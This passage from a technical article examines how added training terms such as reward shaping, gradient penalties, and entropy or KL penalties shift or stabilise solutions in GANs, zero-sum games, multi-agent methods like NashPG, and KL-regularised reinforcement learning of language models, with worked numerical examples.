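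Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the reward, any other kind of added transition reward can make a worse policy look optimal in some task, unless the developer knows more about the task. This matters for reward code written by language models. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) acknowledges that its generated rewards carry no guarantee, partly because they include penalties for stagnation and omit the discount. A bonus paid at every step can favour longer attempts, and even a one-time bonus for a milestone can change which route is best.

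A neutral term can still slow learning. Ng and colleagues found that well-chosen potentials substantially shortened learning, but *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that a bad one can slow it without limit by steering exploration away from useful states. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result that helps explain both effects. For Q-learning with a table of values, shaping is equivalent to using the potential as the initial estimate of each state's value, so learning time depends partly on how much correction those estimates need. This equivalence doesn't automatically extend to neural networks.

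### Penalising the training gradient

Consensus optimisation, one of the GAN methods that converge near the equilibrium, uses a term that also looks neutral. In *The Numerics of GANs*, Mescheder, Nowozin and Geiger (2017) combine both players' gradients into one vector, v, and subtract (g/2)‖v‖² from both players' objectives. In the Dirac-GAN this changes the eigenvalues from ±0.5i to −0.25g ± 0.5i, so the parameters spiral inwards instead of circling. In an experiment on a ring of eight Gaussian clusters, plain training jumped from cluster to cluster, while training with g = 10 converged smoothly to all eight.

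Wang and Yu (2019), in *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks*, use a related penalty to train an image classifier against a network that generates misleading noise. They argue that the penalty doesn't change the set of solutions because the gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero at every solution. Every solution of the target does remain a solution, but the gradient is also zero at maxima and other points that aren't solutions, and the penalty can draw training towards them.

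The simplest case is minimising −x²/2, which has a maximum at 0 and falls without limit on either side. Its gradient is −x, so the squared-gradient penalty is (g/2)x² and the total is ((g − 1)/2)x². When g < 1, gradient descent on the total moves away from 0, as it should, but when g > 1 it converges to 0, where the original loss is highest.

The same thing can happen when the target does have a solution. The loss x⁴/4 − x²/2 has minima at −1 and 1, where it equals −0.25, and a maximum at 0. The penalty does not move either minimum at any g. But at g = 2, the maximum at 0 becomes a third minimum of the total, and every run that starts between −0.41 and 0.41 ends at 0 if the steps are small. Checking that the original minima are still minima would not reveal this problem.

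For any single loss, the penalty changes the curvature h in each direction to h + gh². A direction that curves downwards (h < 0) therefore starts to curve upwards once g exceeds 1/|h|. This requires a downward curvature greater than 100 in magnitude at g = 0.01, but only greater than 0.1 at g = 10.

Mescheder and colleagues acknowledged in 2017 that a high coefficient can make unstable points stable and lead to poor solutions. Their proof that consensus optimisation adds no stationary points assumes that 1/g is never an eigenvalue of the Jacobian of v. In the example with two minima, this assumption fails when g = 2 at x = ±0.41, the two new stationary points that separate the false minimum from the true ones. In 2018, they again listed spurious points of attraction as a drawback of the method.

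Wang and Yu's version is somewhat safer. They add the penalty only to the classifier's objective, and it contains only the noise generator's gradient. When that gradient is zero, the penalty has no effect on the classifier, so the game's stationary points stay the same. Their stability can still change. Take the game F = −θ²/2 + θφ − φ²/4, where θ minimises F and φ maximises it. The point (0, 0) isn't an equilibrium, because changing θ in either direction lowers F. Training without the penalty moves away from this point, but with a penalty weight g above 0.5 it converges there. Wang and Yu used g = 0.01, which they report worked well on different datasets and which would be too small to cause this false convergence in the example game.

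*Differentiable Game Mechanics* (2019) offers a correction called aligned consensus optimisation, which reverses the penalty at any step where its gradient and the target's gradient point in broadly opposite directions. For the loss −x²/2 they always do, so the reversed penalty pushes x away from the maximum. But the method can slow ordinary minimisation, because it makes steep directions steeper relative to flat ones. With g = 1, curvatures of 1 and 100 become 2 and 10,100, so a step small enough to be safe in the steep direction makes very little progress in the flat one.

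### Measuring distortion

Developers of large networks rarely know the target solution or its Hessian, so they have to measure distortion instead of calculating it. They usually run a coefficient sweep, training the same model at several coefficients and scoring each result on the target objective alone. The total loss is a poor guide because it includes the added term. In the one-variable example at c = 0.1, the total loss is 0.091, but only 0.008 comes from the target. In a min-max game, even the target loss can be misleading, and exploitability is a better score.

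If training works at several small coefficients but not at zero, the results can still give an estimate of the solution at zero. Bach (2020), in *On the Effectiveness of Richardson Extrapolation in Machine Learning*, studies an old method from numerical analysis for doing this. By the shift formula, the solution at c is about x* + cΔ, where Δ is an unknown direction, and the solution at 2c is about x* + 2cΔ. Doubling the first and subtracting the second cancels Δ:

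2x_c − x_2c ≈ x*

In the one-variable example, the solutions at c = 0.1 and c = 0.2 are 0.909 and 0.833, so the estimate is 2 × 0.909 − 0.833 = 0.985. This cuts the error from 0.091 to 0.015 without a run at a smaller coefficient. Adding a run at c = 0.3, which gives 0.769, also cancels the next error term. The weights are then 3, −3 and 1, and the estimate is 0.997.

The one-variable example is the smallest case of ridge regression, which fits a linear model with a penalty on its squared weights. Bach tested extrapolation on a larger ridge problem with 200 noisy observations in 40 dimensions. It lowered the best achievable error and allowed a larger coefficient for the same error. Using more runs reduced the error further, but by smaller and smaller amounts. Bach warns that the error constants may become very large when the method cancels many terms.

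Extrapolation depends on the solution moving smoothly as the coefficient changes. Bach's proofs for regularised problems assume a convex loss with a single minimum and positive curvature there, but a neural network's loss may have many minima. Suppose the target loss has a narrow minimum of 0 at x = 1 and another minimum of 0.05 at x = 0. With the penalty c·x² added, the lowest total is near x = 1 when c is below about 0.05 and at x = 0 when c is above it. Extrapolating from the solutions at c = 0.04 and c = 0.08 gives an estimate near 2, which is obviously wrong. The solutions at c = 0.08 and c = 0.16 are both 0, so they agree and give an estimate of 0, although the target solution is 1.

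A third coefficient is a useful check. If the solution moves smoothly, each halving of c should roughly halve the change. The one-variable solution goes from 0.909 to 0.952 to 0.976 as c goes from 0.1 to 0.05 to 0.025, with changes of 0.043 and 0.023. A sudden jump suggests that the runs are in different basins. But no set of large coefficients can rule out a jump at a smaller one, as the agreement at 0.08 and 0.16 shows.

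Extrapolation also amplifies random variation between runs. If runs that differ only in their random seed have a standard deviation of 0.05, then 2x_c − x_2c has a standard deviation of about 0.11, which is larger than the distortion of 0.091 it is supposed to remove. Reducing that noise to 0.015 by averaging would take about 55 seeds at each coefficient. Extrapolating from three coefficients nearly doubles the noise. If results differ more between seeds than between coefficients, the sweep can only put a rough upper limit on the distortion.

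Combining the parameters of separately trained networks tends to be meaningless because the networks differ too much, so extrapolating their scores is usually more practical. Near a smooth minimum the target loss rises with c², so the formula for extrapolating to c = 0 becomes (4L_c − L_2c)/3, where L_c is the target loss at coefficient c. In the one-variable example this gives 0.002, compared with a measured loss of 0.008 and a true value of 0.

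Bach mentions the Sinkhorn algorithm as a case where Richardson extrapolation doesn't help. The algorithm uses an entropy term to find the optimal transport between two distributions. As the term's coefficient falls, the distortion shrinks exponentially rather than in proportion, which leaves little to correct.

### A sweep on block towers

Fuchs, Groth and colleagues (2019), in *Scrutinizing and De-Biasing Intuitive Physics with Neural Stethoscopes*, ran a sweep in which the added term first helped and then hurt. They trained an image network to predict whether a tower of blocks would fall. Whether each block looks stable on its own can mislead the network, because the weight above a block can hold it in place when it would otherwise topple. The training images included only easy towers, where this cue was always right. The network did much worse on hard towers, where the cue was always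 wrong.

The stethoscope is a small second network, attached to the main network's last hidden layer and trained to detect the misleading cue. An adversarial term added to the main network's loss rewarded it for making the stethoscope fail. As the weight of this term increased, accuracy on hard towers rose and accuracy on easy ones stayed high. Overall, the term raised performance from 66% to 88%. At a weight of about 10, main-task performance began to fall, because training did more to make the stethoscope fail than to improve the network's judgements of the towers. The network also began to rely on the cue again, because it had to extract the information the term was meant to suppress in order to push the stethoscope's accuracy below the 50% expected from guessing.

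In this case, extrapolating to a weight of zero would have recovered a network biased by its training images, which was not what the developers wanted. When Fuchs and colleagues reversed the sign of the term, so that the main network helped the stethoscope, accuracy rose slightly on easy towers and fell on hard ones. A sweep scored only on images like those in training would therefore have favoured the wrong sign.

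A helpful second task can also dominate training if its weight is too high. In another experiment, the network trained only on hard towers reached 51% accuracy, about the same as guessing. Fuchs and colleagues then added a term that trained it to identify where a tower would give way. Weights between 0.5 and 16 improved accuracy substantially, up to 90%, but at much larger weights accuracy fell back to about the level of guessing.

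The best adversarial weight also depended on the data. In a test on handwritten digits, Fuchs and colleagues gave the network hints that were often correct in training but useless afterwards. The more reliable the hints were in training, the larger the weight had to be to keep the network from relying on them. When the hints were part of the image itself, the gains quickly disappeared at higher weights because the network also started to suppress information about the digits.

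The block-tower network hadn't settled at a fixed solution, either. When Fuchs and colleagues froze it after adversarial training and kept training the stethoscope, the stethoscope recovered all of its original accuracy. They concluded that the network had kept the misleading information, and that the stethoscope had failed to detect it during adversarial training because the representation kept changing.

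## Can the true equilibrium be recovered from a regularised game?

In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and the players can keep adapting to each other without settling. Developers often add an entropy or KL term to both players' payoffs, which makes the strategies converge to a regularised equilibrium. But at that equilibrium, a player can still gain under the original payoffs by changing its strategy.

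Older algorithms get around the problem by averaging all the strategies played so far. This average can approach a Nash equilibrium even if the strategies themselves circle forever. A short list of probabilities is easy to average, but as Fiegel, Menard and colleagues point out in *The Harder Path* (2025), it isn't clear how to average policies stored in neural networks. Much recent research therefore aims for last-iterate convergence, in which the current strategies approach the equilibrium.

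### A game with two actions

Suppose the row player receives 2 if both players choose their first action, 1 if both choose their second, and −1 otherwise. The column player receives the opposite amounts. If the row player chooses its first action with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player's expected payoff is

5pq − 2p − 2q + 1

The slope of this payoff in p is 5q − 2, which is zero at q = 0.4, so the row player is then indifferent between the two actions. Likewise, the column player is indifferent at p = 0.4. The Nash equilibrium is therefore p = q = 0.4, where the row player earns 0.2 on average.

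Now give each player a bonus of τ times the entropy of its own strategy. The regularised equilibrium solves

τ log(p/(1 − p)) = 5q − 2

τ log(q/(1 − q)) = 2 − 5p

The table gives the solutions. Exploitability here is the sum of what the two players could gain by switching to their best responses. The last column gives the number of gradient steps needed to reduce the distance to the regularised equilibrium tenfold, starting nearby and using the best fixed step size.

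| Coefficient τ | p | q | Exploitability | Steps per tenfold reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0 | never converges |
| 0.01 | 0.401 | 0.399 | 0.003 | about 66,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.409 | 0.393 | 0.03 | about 670 |
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.20 | 9 |
| 10 | 0.511 | 0.486 | 0.48 | 1 |

At τ = 1, nearly all the exploitability comes from the row player's shift. A column player that always plays its second action gains 0.17, while the row player's best response gains 0.02.

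At τ = 1, the column player plays its first action 39.1% of the time, down from 40%, even though its entropy bonus pushes it towards an even split. This happens because the row player's bonus raises p to 0.489, which makes the column player's first action less attractive. Each player's shift therefore depends on the other player's entropy term as well as its own.

For small τ, exploitability is proportional to τ, whereas the target loss in the one-variable example rose only with the square of the coefficient. Exploitability rises faster because an opponent can respond to any small shift by switching entirely to one action.

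The value of the game, meaning the row player's payoff at equilibrium, is much less sensitive to regularisation. *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zeng, Doan and Romberg, 2022) bounds the change in value in terms of the coefficient τ. In a one-shot game where each player has two actions, the value can change by at most 0.69τ. At τ = 1 it actually changes from 0.20 to 0.22, with the bonuses included, although an opponent can now exploit the strategies.

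### Why the added term makes learning converge

Without a bonus, gradient training changes p at the rate 5q − 2 and q at the rate 2 − 5p. The strategies therefore circle the point (0.4, 0.4), just as the parameters of the Dirac-GAN circle their equilibrium. Two runs that start from different strategies always stay the same distance apart. *NashPG* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that in every zero-sum matrix game, the players' gradients on average pull two different strategy pairs neither closer together nor farther apart.

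An entropy bonus adds a pull towards an even split, which grows as a strategy moves away from it. In this game, the distance between any two runs then shrinks at a rate of at least 4τ per unit of time, so at τ = 0.1 it falls by at least 32% in each unit. A game with such a guaranteed rate is called strongly monotone. All runs end up in the same place, so the regularised game has exactly one equilibrium, and small enough steps lead to it.

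Strong monotonicity doesn't determine where the regularised game's equilibrium is. A very small coefficient τ can bring it close to the Nash equilibrium, but also makes it slow to reach. When τ falls tenfold, the pull towards the regularised equilibrium is ten times weaker, and the step size must also be about ten times smaller to stop the rotation from pushing the strategies outwards. Training then takes about 100 times as many steps.

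### Shrinking the coefficient

An approach that takes less computation, called annealing, is to start with a large coefficient and lower it during training. Zeng and colleagues analyse this for Markov games, which move between states as a board game does. Their first schedule holds the coefficient fixed until training is close to the regularised equilibrium, cuts it by a constant factor and repeats. It needs on the order of 1/ε³ gradient updates to reach an error of ε. Their second schedule lowers the coefficient slightly at every update. Its error after k updates falls as k^(−1/3), so halving the error takes eight times as many updates.

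These guarantees apply to the original equilibrium and to the latest strategies. Zeng and colleagues compare them with an earlier analysis of the same kind of training without an entropy term. That analysis covered only the average strategy and implied a rate no better than k^(−1/10.5). At that rate, halving the error takes about 1,400 times as many updates. However, both schedules assume exact gradients, which require full knowledge of the game.

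In a game small enough to solve exactly, Richardson extrapolation also works. The regularised equilibria at τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.2 are (0.409, 0.393) and (0.418, 0.387). Extrapolating from them to τ = 0 gives (0.399, 0.398), which has an exploitability of 0.006 instead of 0.03.

### Moving the reference strategy

The alternative is to keep the coefficient large and change the strategy that the term pulls towards. An entropy bonus is the same as a KL penalty towards the uniform strategy, apart from a constant. We can replace the uniform strategy with any other reference strategy, solve the regularised game, make the solution the new reference, and solve again.

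In the example with τ = 1, the first round uses an even split as the reference and gives (0.489, 0.391). Later rounds spiral in towards the Nash equilibrium:

| Round | p | q | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.489 | 0.391 | 0.196 |
| 2 | 0.432 | 0.354 | 0.155 |
| 3 | 0.390 | 0.366 | 0.099 |
| 5 | 0.387 | 0.407 | 0.060 |
| 8 | 0.404 | 0.400 | 0.008 |
| 10 | 0.400 | 0.398 | 0.004 |

Each round is quick to solve because the coefficient stays at 1. Within a round, about 27 gradient steps reduce the error a thousandfold, so ten rounds take roughly 270. A fixed coefficient of 0.01 gives similar exploitability but needs about 66,000 steps for each tenfold reduction in distance.

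This works because a KL penalty has zero gradient where the strategy equals the reference. If the reference is already a Nash equilibrium, it therefore remains the solution when the penalty is added. Conversely, if a round leaves the reference unchanged, the penalty had no effect there, so the strategies must be a Nash equilibrium of the original game. The penalty shifts the solution in every round, but the shift vanishes as the rounds converge.

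Yu and colleagues also prove that the rounds make steady progress. Let B(x; y) be a Bregman divergence, a family of distance-like measures that includes KL. If z* is a Nash equilibrium, ρ the current reference and M(ρ) the solution of the regularised game, then

B(z*; ρ) ≥ B(z*; M(ρ)) + B(M(ρ); ρ)

Each round therefore brings the strategies closer to z* by at least the divergence between the old reference and the new solution. The sum of these divergences over all rounds can't exceed the initial divergence from z*, so they shrink to zero. The strategies stop moving only at an equilibrium, so they converge to one. The proof holds for any positive coefficient, though the strategies move less in each round when the coefficient is larger.

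Several methods build on this idea. Magnetic Mirror Descent (MMD) solves the game for a fixed reference, called the magnet, so its basic version finds a regularised equilibrium, though its inventors also suggested moving the magnet or annealing the coefficient. Regularised Nash Dynamics (R-NaD), which DeepMind used to train an agent to play the board game Stratego, puts the regularisation into the rewards and periodically resets the reference. Adaptively perturbed mirror descent (APMD) adds a similar regularising term to the gradient. Yu and colleagues introduce Iterative MMD (IMMD), which uses MMD to solve each round, and NashPG, a version for neural networks. The table follows their comparison.

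| Method | Reference | Where the term enters | Limit guaranteed in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMD, basic version | Fixed | Payoff | Regularised equilibrium |
| R-NaD | Reset periodically | Rewards | Nash equilibrium, if each round is exact |
| APMD | Reset periodically | Gradient | Nash equilibrium |
| IMMD | Reset when a round converges | Payoff | Nash equilibrium |
| NashPG | Reset after a set number of updates | Policy's training objective | None |

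### From the theorem to NashPG

IMMD and APMD evaluate every decision point in the game, which is impossible in a large one. NashPG learns from sampled games instead:

1. Copy the two players' current policies and keep the copies as references.
2. Play a batch of games with the current policies.
3. Use the results to update each policy towards higher reward, minus α times the KL divergence from its reference, averaged over the situations that came up in play.
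4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a set number of times, then return to step 1.

Each update can use an existing algorithm such as PPO, and the paper's code differs from ordinary two-player PPO by only about 20 lines. Most of the experiments used 25 rounds of 10,000 updates each.

Yu and colleagues give three reasons why the convergence theorem applies to IMMD but not to NashPG. First, with a KL penalty, the theorem requires a Nash equilibrium that gives every action some probability, which many games lack. In Kuhn poker, a game with three cards, calling a bet with the lowest card always loses, so the first player never does it in equilibrium. Second, the theorem measures the divergence between probabilities over complete plans for the game, whereas NashPG averages the divergence over the situations reached in play. That average depends on how the opponent plays and changes during training. Third,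 NashPG resets its reference after a fixed number of updates, whether or not the round has converged.

The experiments are therefore the main evidence that NashPG works. Yu and colleagues tested it on seven games, from Kuhn poker, with 12 distinguishable situations, to Battleship, with at least 2.9 × 10³⁵. In the four smallest games, where they could compute exploitability exactly, NashPG matched the other methods on Kuhn poker and matched or beat them on the other three. MMD usually ended with higher exploitability, as we would expect from a method with a fixed reference.

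The coefficient still affected the results when Yu and colleagues varied it on Kuhn poker and the slightly larger Leduc poker. Final exploitability was high at both extremes for NashPG, R-NaD and MMD. Small coefficients failed to control sampling noise, while large ones moved MMD's solution away from the Nash equilibrium. Because NashPG and R-NaD move the reference, large coefficients mainly slowed their progress instead, and their runs were still short of the equilibrium when training ended. NashPG did not diverge on these games at coefficients of 0.2 and above.

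For the three largest games, Yu and colleagues trained a new PPO agent against each finished policy and measured how much it won. This gives only a lower bound on exploitability, since a better-trained opponent might win more. They also played NashPG against the other methods for 1,024 games per match. In Battleship, where a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, NashPG's average payoff against R-NaD was 0.107, which means winning about 55% of games. Against MMD it was only 0.004, with a standard deviation of 0.007 across five runs. The difference from MMD was also within the noise in Liar's Dice, though NashPG clearly beat MMD at Texas Hold'em. A regularised equilibrium can evidently play about as well as NashPG in some large games, but these matches don't reveal weaknesses that neither player has learned to exploit.

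R-NaD also moves its reference, so something else must explain why it performed worse. It uses a less common update rule. When Yu and colleagues replaced this rule with PPO, R-NaD came close to NashPG in the larger games, though it sometimes did worse in the smallest. The quality of the optimiser therefore seems to have mattered more in the large games than how the regularisation was applied.

An entropy bonus may also distort NashPG's result, because the PPO settings that the paper lists as shared between methods include an entropy coefficient of 0.1. If NashPG used this bonus alongside its KL term, moving the KL reference would not remove the bonus's effect. In the two-action game, an entropy coefficient of 0.1 leaves an exploitability of 0.03 no matter how many times the players reset their reference.

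### Annealing under sampling noise

Yu and colleagues also tested annealing, using MMD on Kuhn poker. They lowered the coefficient linearly from 0.2 or 0.4 to 0.001, with four runs for each setting. Exploitability fell steadily at first but rose as the coefficient became small, and the runs eventually diverged. Lowering the learning rate to zero at the same time slowed training, and the runs still diverged late. They conclude that annealing is inherently unstable when gradients come from sampled games.

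With a fixed learning rate, some failure is to be expected, because MMD's convergence theorem requires the coefficient to be at least a certain multiple of the learning rate, and a falling coefficient eventually breaks this condition. Noise makes this worse by scattering the results around the equilibrium. The scatter depends on the learning rate, as in the one-variable example, but it also grows as the coefficient falls, because the pull back to the equilibrium weakens. Its variance is roughly proportional to the learning rate divided by the coefficient. When both fell linearly, this ratio hardly changed until the very end of training, so there was little reason to expect the scatter to shrink.

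Results from 2026 suggest that "inherently unstable" is too strong. Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues prove in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* that annealing can reach the Nash equilibrium even when players have very noisy information. After t rounds, their coefficient is proportional to t^(−1/4), up to a logarithmic factor, and their learning rate is proportional to t^(−3/4). The learning rate falls much faster than the coefficient, unlike in the Kuhn poker test. They also replace entropy with a different regulariser.

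Under bandit feedback, each player sees only its own action and the resulting payoff. To estimate an action's payoff, a player divides the payoff it received by the probability of having chosen that action. The estimate is right on average, but an action with a probability of 1% produces an estimate 100 times its payoff when the player chooses it. The log-barrier regulariser, −Σ log π(a), rises steeply as any action's probability π(a) approaches zero. It keeps the effect of each sampled estimate on the strategy bounded, whereas entropy bounds that effect only on average.

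Fiegel and colleagues had used entropy and KL terms in their 2025 paper. They proved convergence for a coefficient, τ, chosen in advance for a known number of rounds, T. The distortion is at most proportional to τ, and the remaining training error is proportional to 1/(τ√T). These two errors balance when τ is about T^(−1/4), and exploitability then falls at the same rate. But they could not prove that a gradually shrinking coefficient would work, because the regularised equilibrium can approach the true one too slowly if some of the true equilibrium's probabilities are zero, which is common in poker.

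They also proved that independent players can't do better than T^(−1/4) if they want this kind of guarantee for the strategies they are actually playing. This is because as one player approaches equilibrium, the other gets less of the information it needs from its own payoffs. In the two-action game, when the column player is at q = 0.4, both of the row player's actions have a payoff of 0.2, so the row player learns nothing from playing them about which mixture is safe.

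If the players can see each other's actions, they can estimate the whole payoff table and learn faster. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, reach a convergence rate of t^(−1/2) in this case. Their algorithm repeatedly estimates the payoff table, solves the estimated game with a log-barrier, and plays the solution for twice as long as the previous one.

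The latest of these papers, *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence in Zero-Sum Markov Games with Bandit Feedback* (Zhang, 2026), extends the slower rate to Markov games. It also uses a log-barrier, but sets the pace of annealing from the training data. Players in a Markov game have to estimate the value of future states, and those estimates change what each player is trying to learn. When the estimates are far from the latest observed values, the algorithm lowers the coefficient more slowly. The result assumes that play keeps returning to every state, whatever strategies the players use.

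The table compares the rates, ignoring logarithmic factors. "Own payoffs" means that a player doesn't see its opponent's actions.

| Game and feedback | Result | Exploitability after t rounds | Extra rounds to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix game, own payoffs | Best rate in 2023 | t^(−1/8) | 256 times as many |
| Matrix game, own payoffs | Fiegel and colleagues, 2026 | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |
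| Matrix game, opponent's actions visible | Hait and colleagues | t^(−1/2) | 4 times |
| Markov game, own payoffs | Same feedback, 2023 | slightly slower than t^(−1/9) | over 512 times |
| Markov game, own payoffs | Zhang | t^(−1/4) | 16 times |

These proofs cover strategies stored as tables of probabilities. They show that sampling noise alone doesn't rule out annealing, but they don't cover neural networks trained with PPO, where Yu and colleagues saw annealing fail. The constants may also be large. Fiegel and colleagues acknowledge that theirs would be high in theory, though they expect reasonable values in practice. For a neural network, moving the reference therefore has better experimental support than annealing, even though NashPG has no convergence theorem.

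### Learning without an added term

Another way to avoid distortion is to find learning rules that converge without regularisation. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, revive the Brown–von Neumann–Nash (BNN) dynamics, a rule from evolutionary game theory. It changes the probability of each action a at the rate

[u(a) − ū]₊ − π(a) Σ [u(a′) − ū]₊

where u(a) is the action's expected payoff, ū is the average payoff of the current strategy, and [x]₊ means x if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The first part adds probability to actions that beat the average. The second takes the same total away from all actions in proportion to their current probabilities. At a Nash equilibrium no action beats the average, so the strategy stops changing.

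In a zero-sum game with exact payoffs, the rule converges to a Nash equilibrium. The sum of the squared positive differences falls whenever any player has a better action available. The rule doesn't require choosing a coefficient or resetting a reference.

Sampling noise reintroduces distortion. Suppose an action is exactly as good as the average, but the estimate of its advantage has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The rule raises the action's probability when the error is positive and ignores negative errors, so [x]₊ averages about 0.4 instead of 0. Zhang and Stella prove that the strategies then approach only a neighbourhood of the equilibrium, whose size depends on the noise. Less noise shrinks this neighbourhood, but a fixed entropy term distorts the result even when the payoffs are known exactly.

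The BNN rule was compared with APMD on biased versions of rock-paper-scissors, in which one matchup pays 12 and the others pay 1. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium is an even split, so an entropy term doesn't shift it at any coefficient. In the biased versions, players at equilibrium choose scissors about 86% of the time, so an entropy term can distort the result. The BNN rule converged faster and more smoothly than APMD, but APMD sometimes ended with lower exploitability because the BNN rule had reached its noise limit.

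For poker, Zhang and Stella used neural networks and compared their BNN method with R-NaD. Both were stable on Kuhn and Leduc poker, but the BNN method did better when the stakes changed during training, which is when a reference left over from the old game is most likely to misdirect training. Leduc poker has only 936 distinguishable situations, so these tests don't show whether the method would work on games as large as those used for NashPG.

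### When the shift is wanted

In some games, an agent can learn a Nash equilibrium that developers don't want. For example, suppose two drivers each earn 1 if they drive on the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Both driving on the left is an equilibrium, and so is both driving on the right. An agent trained only against copies of itself may learn either, and half the time it will learn the opposite side from the people it later drives among and earn 0.

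A KL penalty can select the equilibrium that people already play. Suppose people drive on the right 95% of the time, and we use this as the reference. With a coefficient of 1, the game has only one equilibrium, in which both drivers choose the right 98% of the time. A coefficient of 0.1 is more dangerous here, because the benefit of matching the other driver outweighs the penalty and driving on the left becomes an equilibrium again.

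Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players form and break alliances, has this problem on a much larger scale. An agent trained by self-play can learn conventions that no human follows. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained agents for the version without messages. They first trained a network to imitate human games, then used a KL penalty to keep the agents' play close to the network's while the agents learned to win. The penalty also gave the agents a more realistic model of the other players. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two of these agents had higher average scores than every person who played more than two games.

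The goal was strong play among people, and the original payoffs alone don't describe how people play, so removing the penalty's effect would have defeated its purpose. The convergence results for two-player zero-sum games don't apply to a seven-player game, so the tournament is better evidence for the method than any guarantee about its equilibrium.

### Language models as players

Training a language model can also be a two-player game. Human preferences between answers may be circular, and a single reward score can't represent circular preferences. Suppose people prefer answer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each time by 70% to 30%. If a model always gives the same answer, an opponent can win 70% of comparisons by always giving the answer people prefer to it. But a model that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any opponent. Hait and colleagues note that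 researchers often treat preference learning as a zero-sum game like this, in which both players have the same options.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) trains a model to find the equilibrium of such a game, but adds a KL penalty towards a reference policy. Its main algorithm starts each update from a mixture of the current policy and the reference, and provably converges to the regularised equilibrium. Fiegel and colleagues describe their 2025 method for bandit feedback as similar.

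The distance between the two equilibria depends on the reference model. Suppose it gives A 80% of the time and B and C 10% each. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, the regularised equilibrium gives A, B and C about 58%, 8% and 34% of the time. An opponent that always gives C wins 60% of comparisons against it. If the reference model gave all three answers equally often, the same penalty would not move the equilibrium.

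If the KL term is meant to keep the text fluent or guard against errors in the preference data, the regularised equilibrium may be the right target. But then the claim that no other policy is preferred to the trained one more than half the time no longer holds. Resetting the reference would make the claim true again in this example, but it would also gradually remove the original model's influence.

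*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) sets a generator that writes faulty reasoning against a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution and learns to catch the errors. The paper guarantees that the regularised equilibrium has full support, meaning that it gives every available output some probability. This guarantee comes from the added regularisation terms. The slope of entropy becomes infinite as a probability approaches zero, so dropping an output completely is never worthwhile. Without these terms, the game has no such property, and its equilibrium may ignore many kinds of error.

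Full support can also include outputs that almost never occur in practice. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, an erroneous output that earns 1 less than another is about 22,000 times less likely. The reward model would almost never be trained on that error, although it still counts as part of the generator's strategy in the theorem.

Neither theorem shows how exploitable the trained models are under the original payoffs. Comparing the new model with older ones doesn't measure this, since the older models may not exploit its weaknesses. A closer test would use Yu and colleagues' method for large games, which is to freeze the trained model, train a new opponent against it without the penalty, and report how much that opponent wins. In a preference game, a win rate well above 50% would show that the model is far from the original equilibrium, but a rate near 50% might only mean that the opponent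 needed more training.

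## What does a KL penalty do to a language model trained by reinforcement learning?

Most language-model training optimises only one model. The model writes answers, a reward function scores them, and a KL penalty discourages the model from moving far from a reference policy, usually a copy of the model from before this training. If the reward function is fixed, the penalised problem has an exact solution. We can use it to calculate how much the penalty worsens the result when the reward is correct, and how much it protects the result when the reward is faulty.

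### The penalised optimum

For a given question, let r(a) be the reward for answer a, ρ(a) the reference policy's probability of giving that answer, and π(a) the trained policy's probability. The objective is

J(π) = Σ π(a) r(a) − b KL(π‖ρ)

where b is the coefficient. To find the best policy, define a new distribution:

π*(a) = ρ(a) e^(r(a)/b) / Z, with Z = Σ ρ(a) e^(r(a)/b)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(a) = b log(π*(a)/ρ(a)) + b log Z. If we substitute this for r(a) in the objective, the reference probabilities cancel, leaving

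J(π) = b log Z − b KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) gives the same solution and notes that nearly all training on human feedback uses this objective.

The policy that maximises reward minus the KL penalty is the reference policy with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Answers with equal rewards keep their relative probabilities, and an answer the reference policy never gives still has zero probability.

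### When the reward is correct

Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The odds of being correct are the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. The optimal policy's odds are the reference policy's odds multiplied by e^(1/b), which is 2.7 at b = 1 and about 22,000 at b = 0.1. The table gives the optimal policy's success rate for four reference policies.

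| Reference is right | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | b = 0.1 | b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% of the time | 54% | 76% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 6.9% | 99.6% | over 99.9% |
| Once in 10,000 | 0.03% | 0.07% | 69% | over 99.9% |
| Once in a million | 0.0003% | 0.0007% | 2.2% | 99.8% |

The penalty for learning to answer correctly is largest on questions the reference model rarely gets right. A policy that is always right has a KL divergence of at least log(1/p) from a reference that is right with probability p. This minimum is 1.2 when p is 30% and 9.2 when p is 1 in 10,000. With a coefficient of b = 0.1, the penalty for perfect accuracy is therefore at least 0.12 in the first case and 0.92 in the second, which cancels nearly all the reward. A coefficient that barely affects easy questions can thus limit the model's accuracy on the hardest ones.

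However, the required value of 1/b grows only with the logarithm of the difficulty. For the optimal policy to be right 99% of the time, b must be below about 0.18 if the reference model is right 30% of the time, 0.072 if it is right 1 time in 10,000, and 0.054 if it is right one time in a million.

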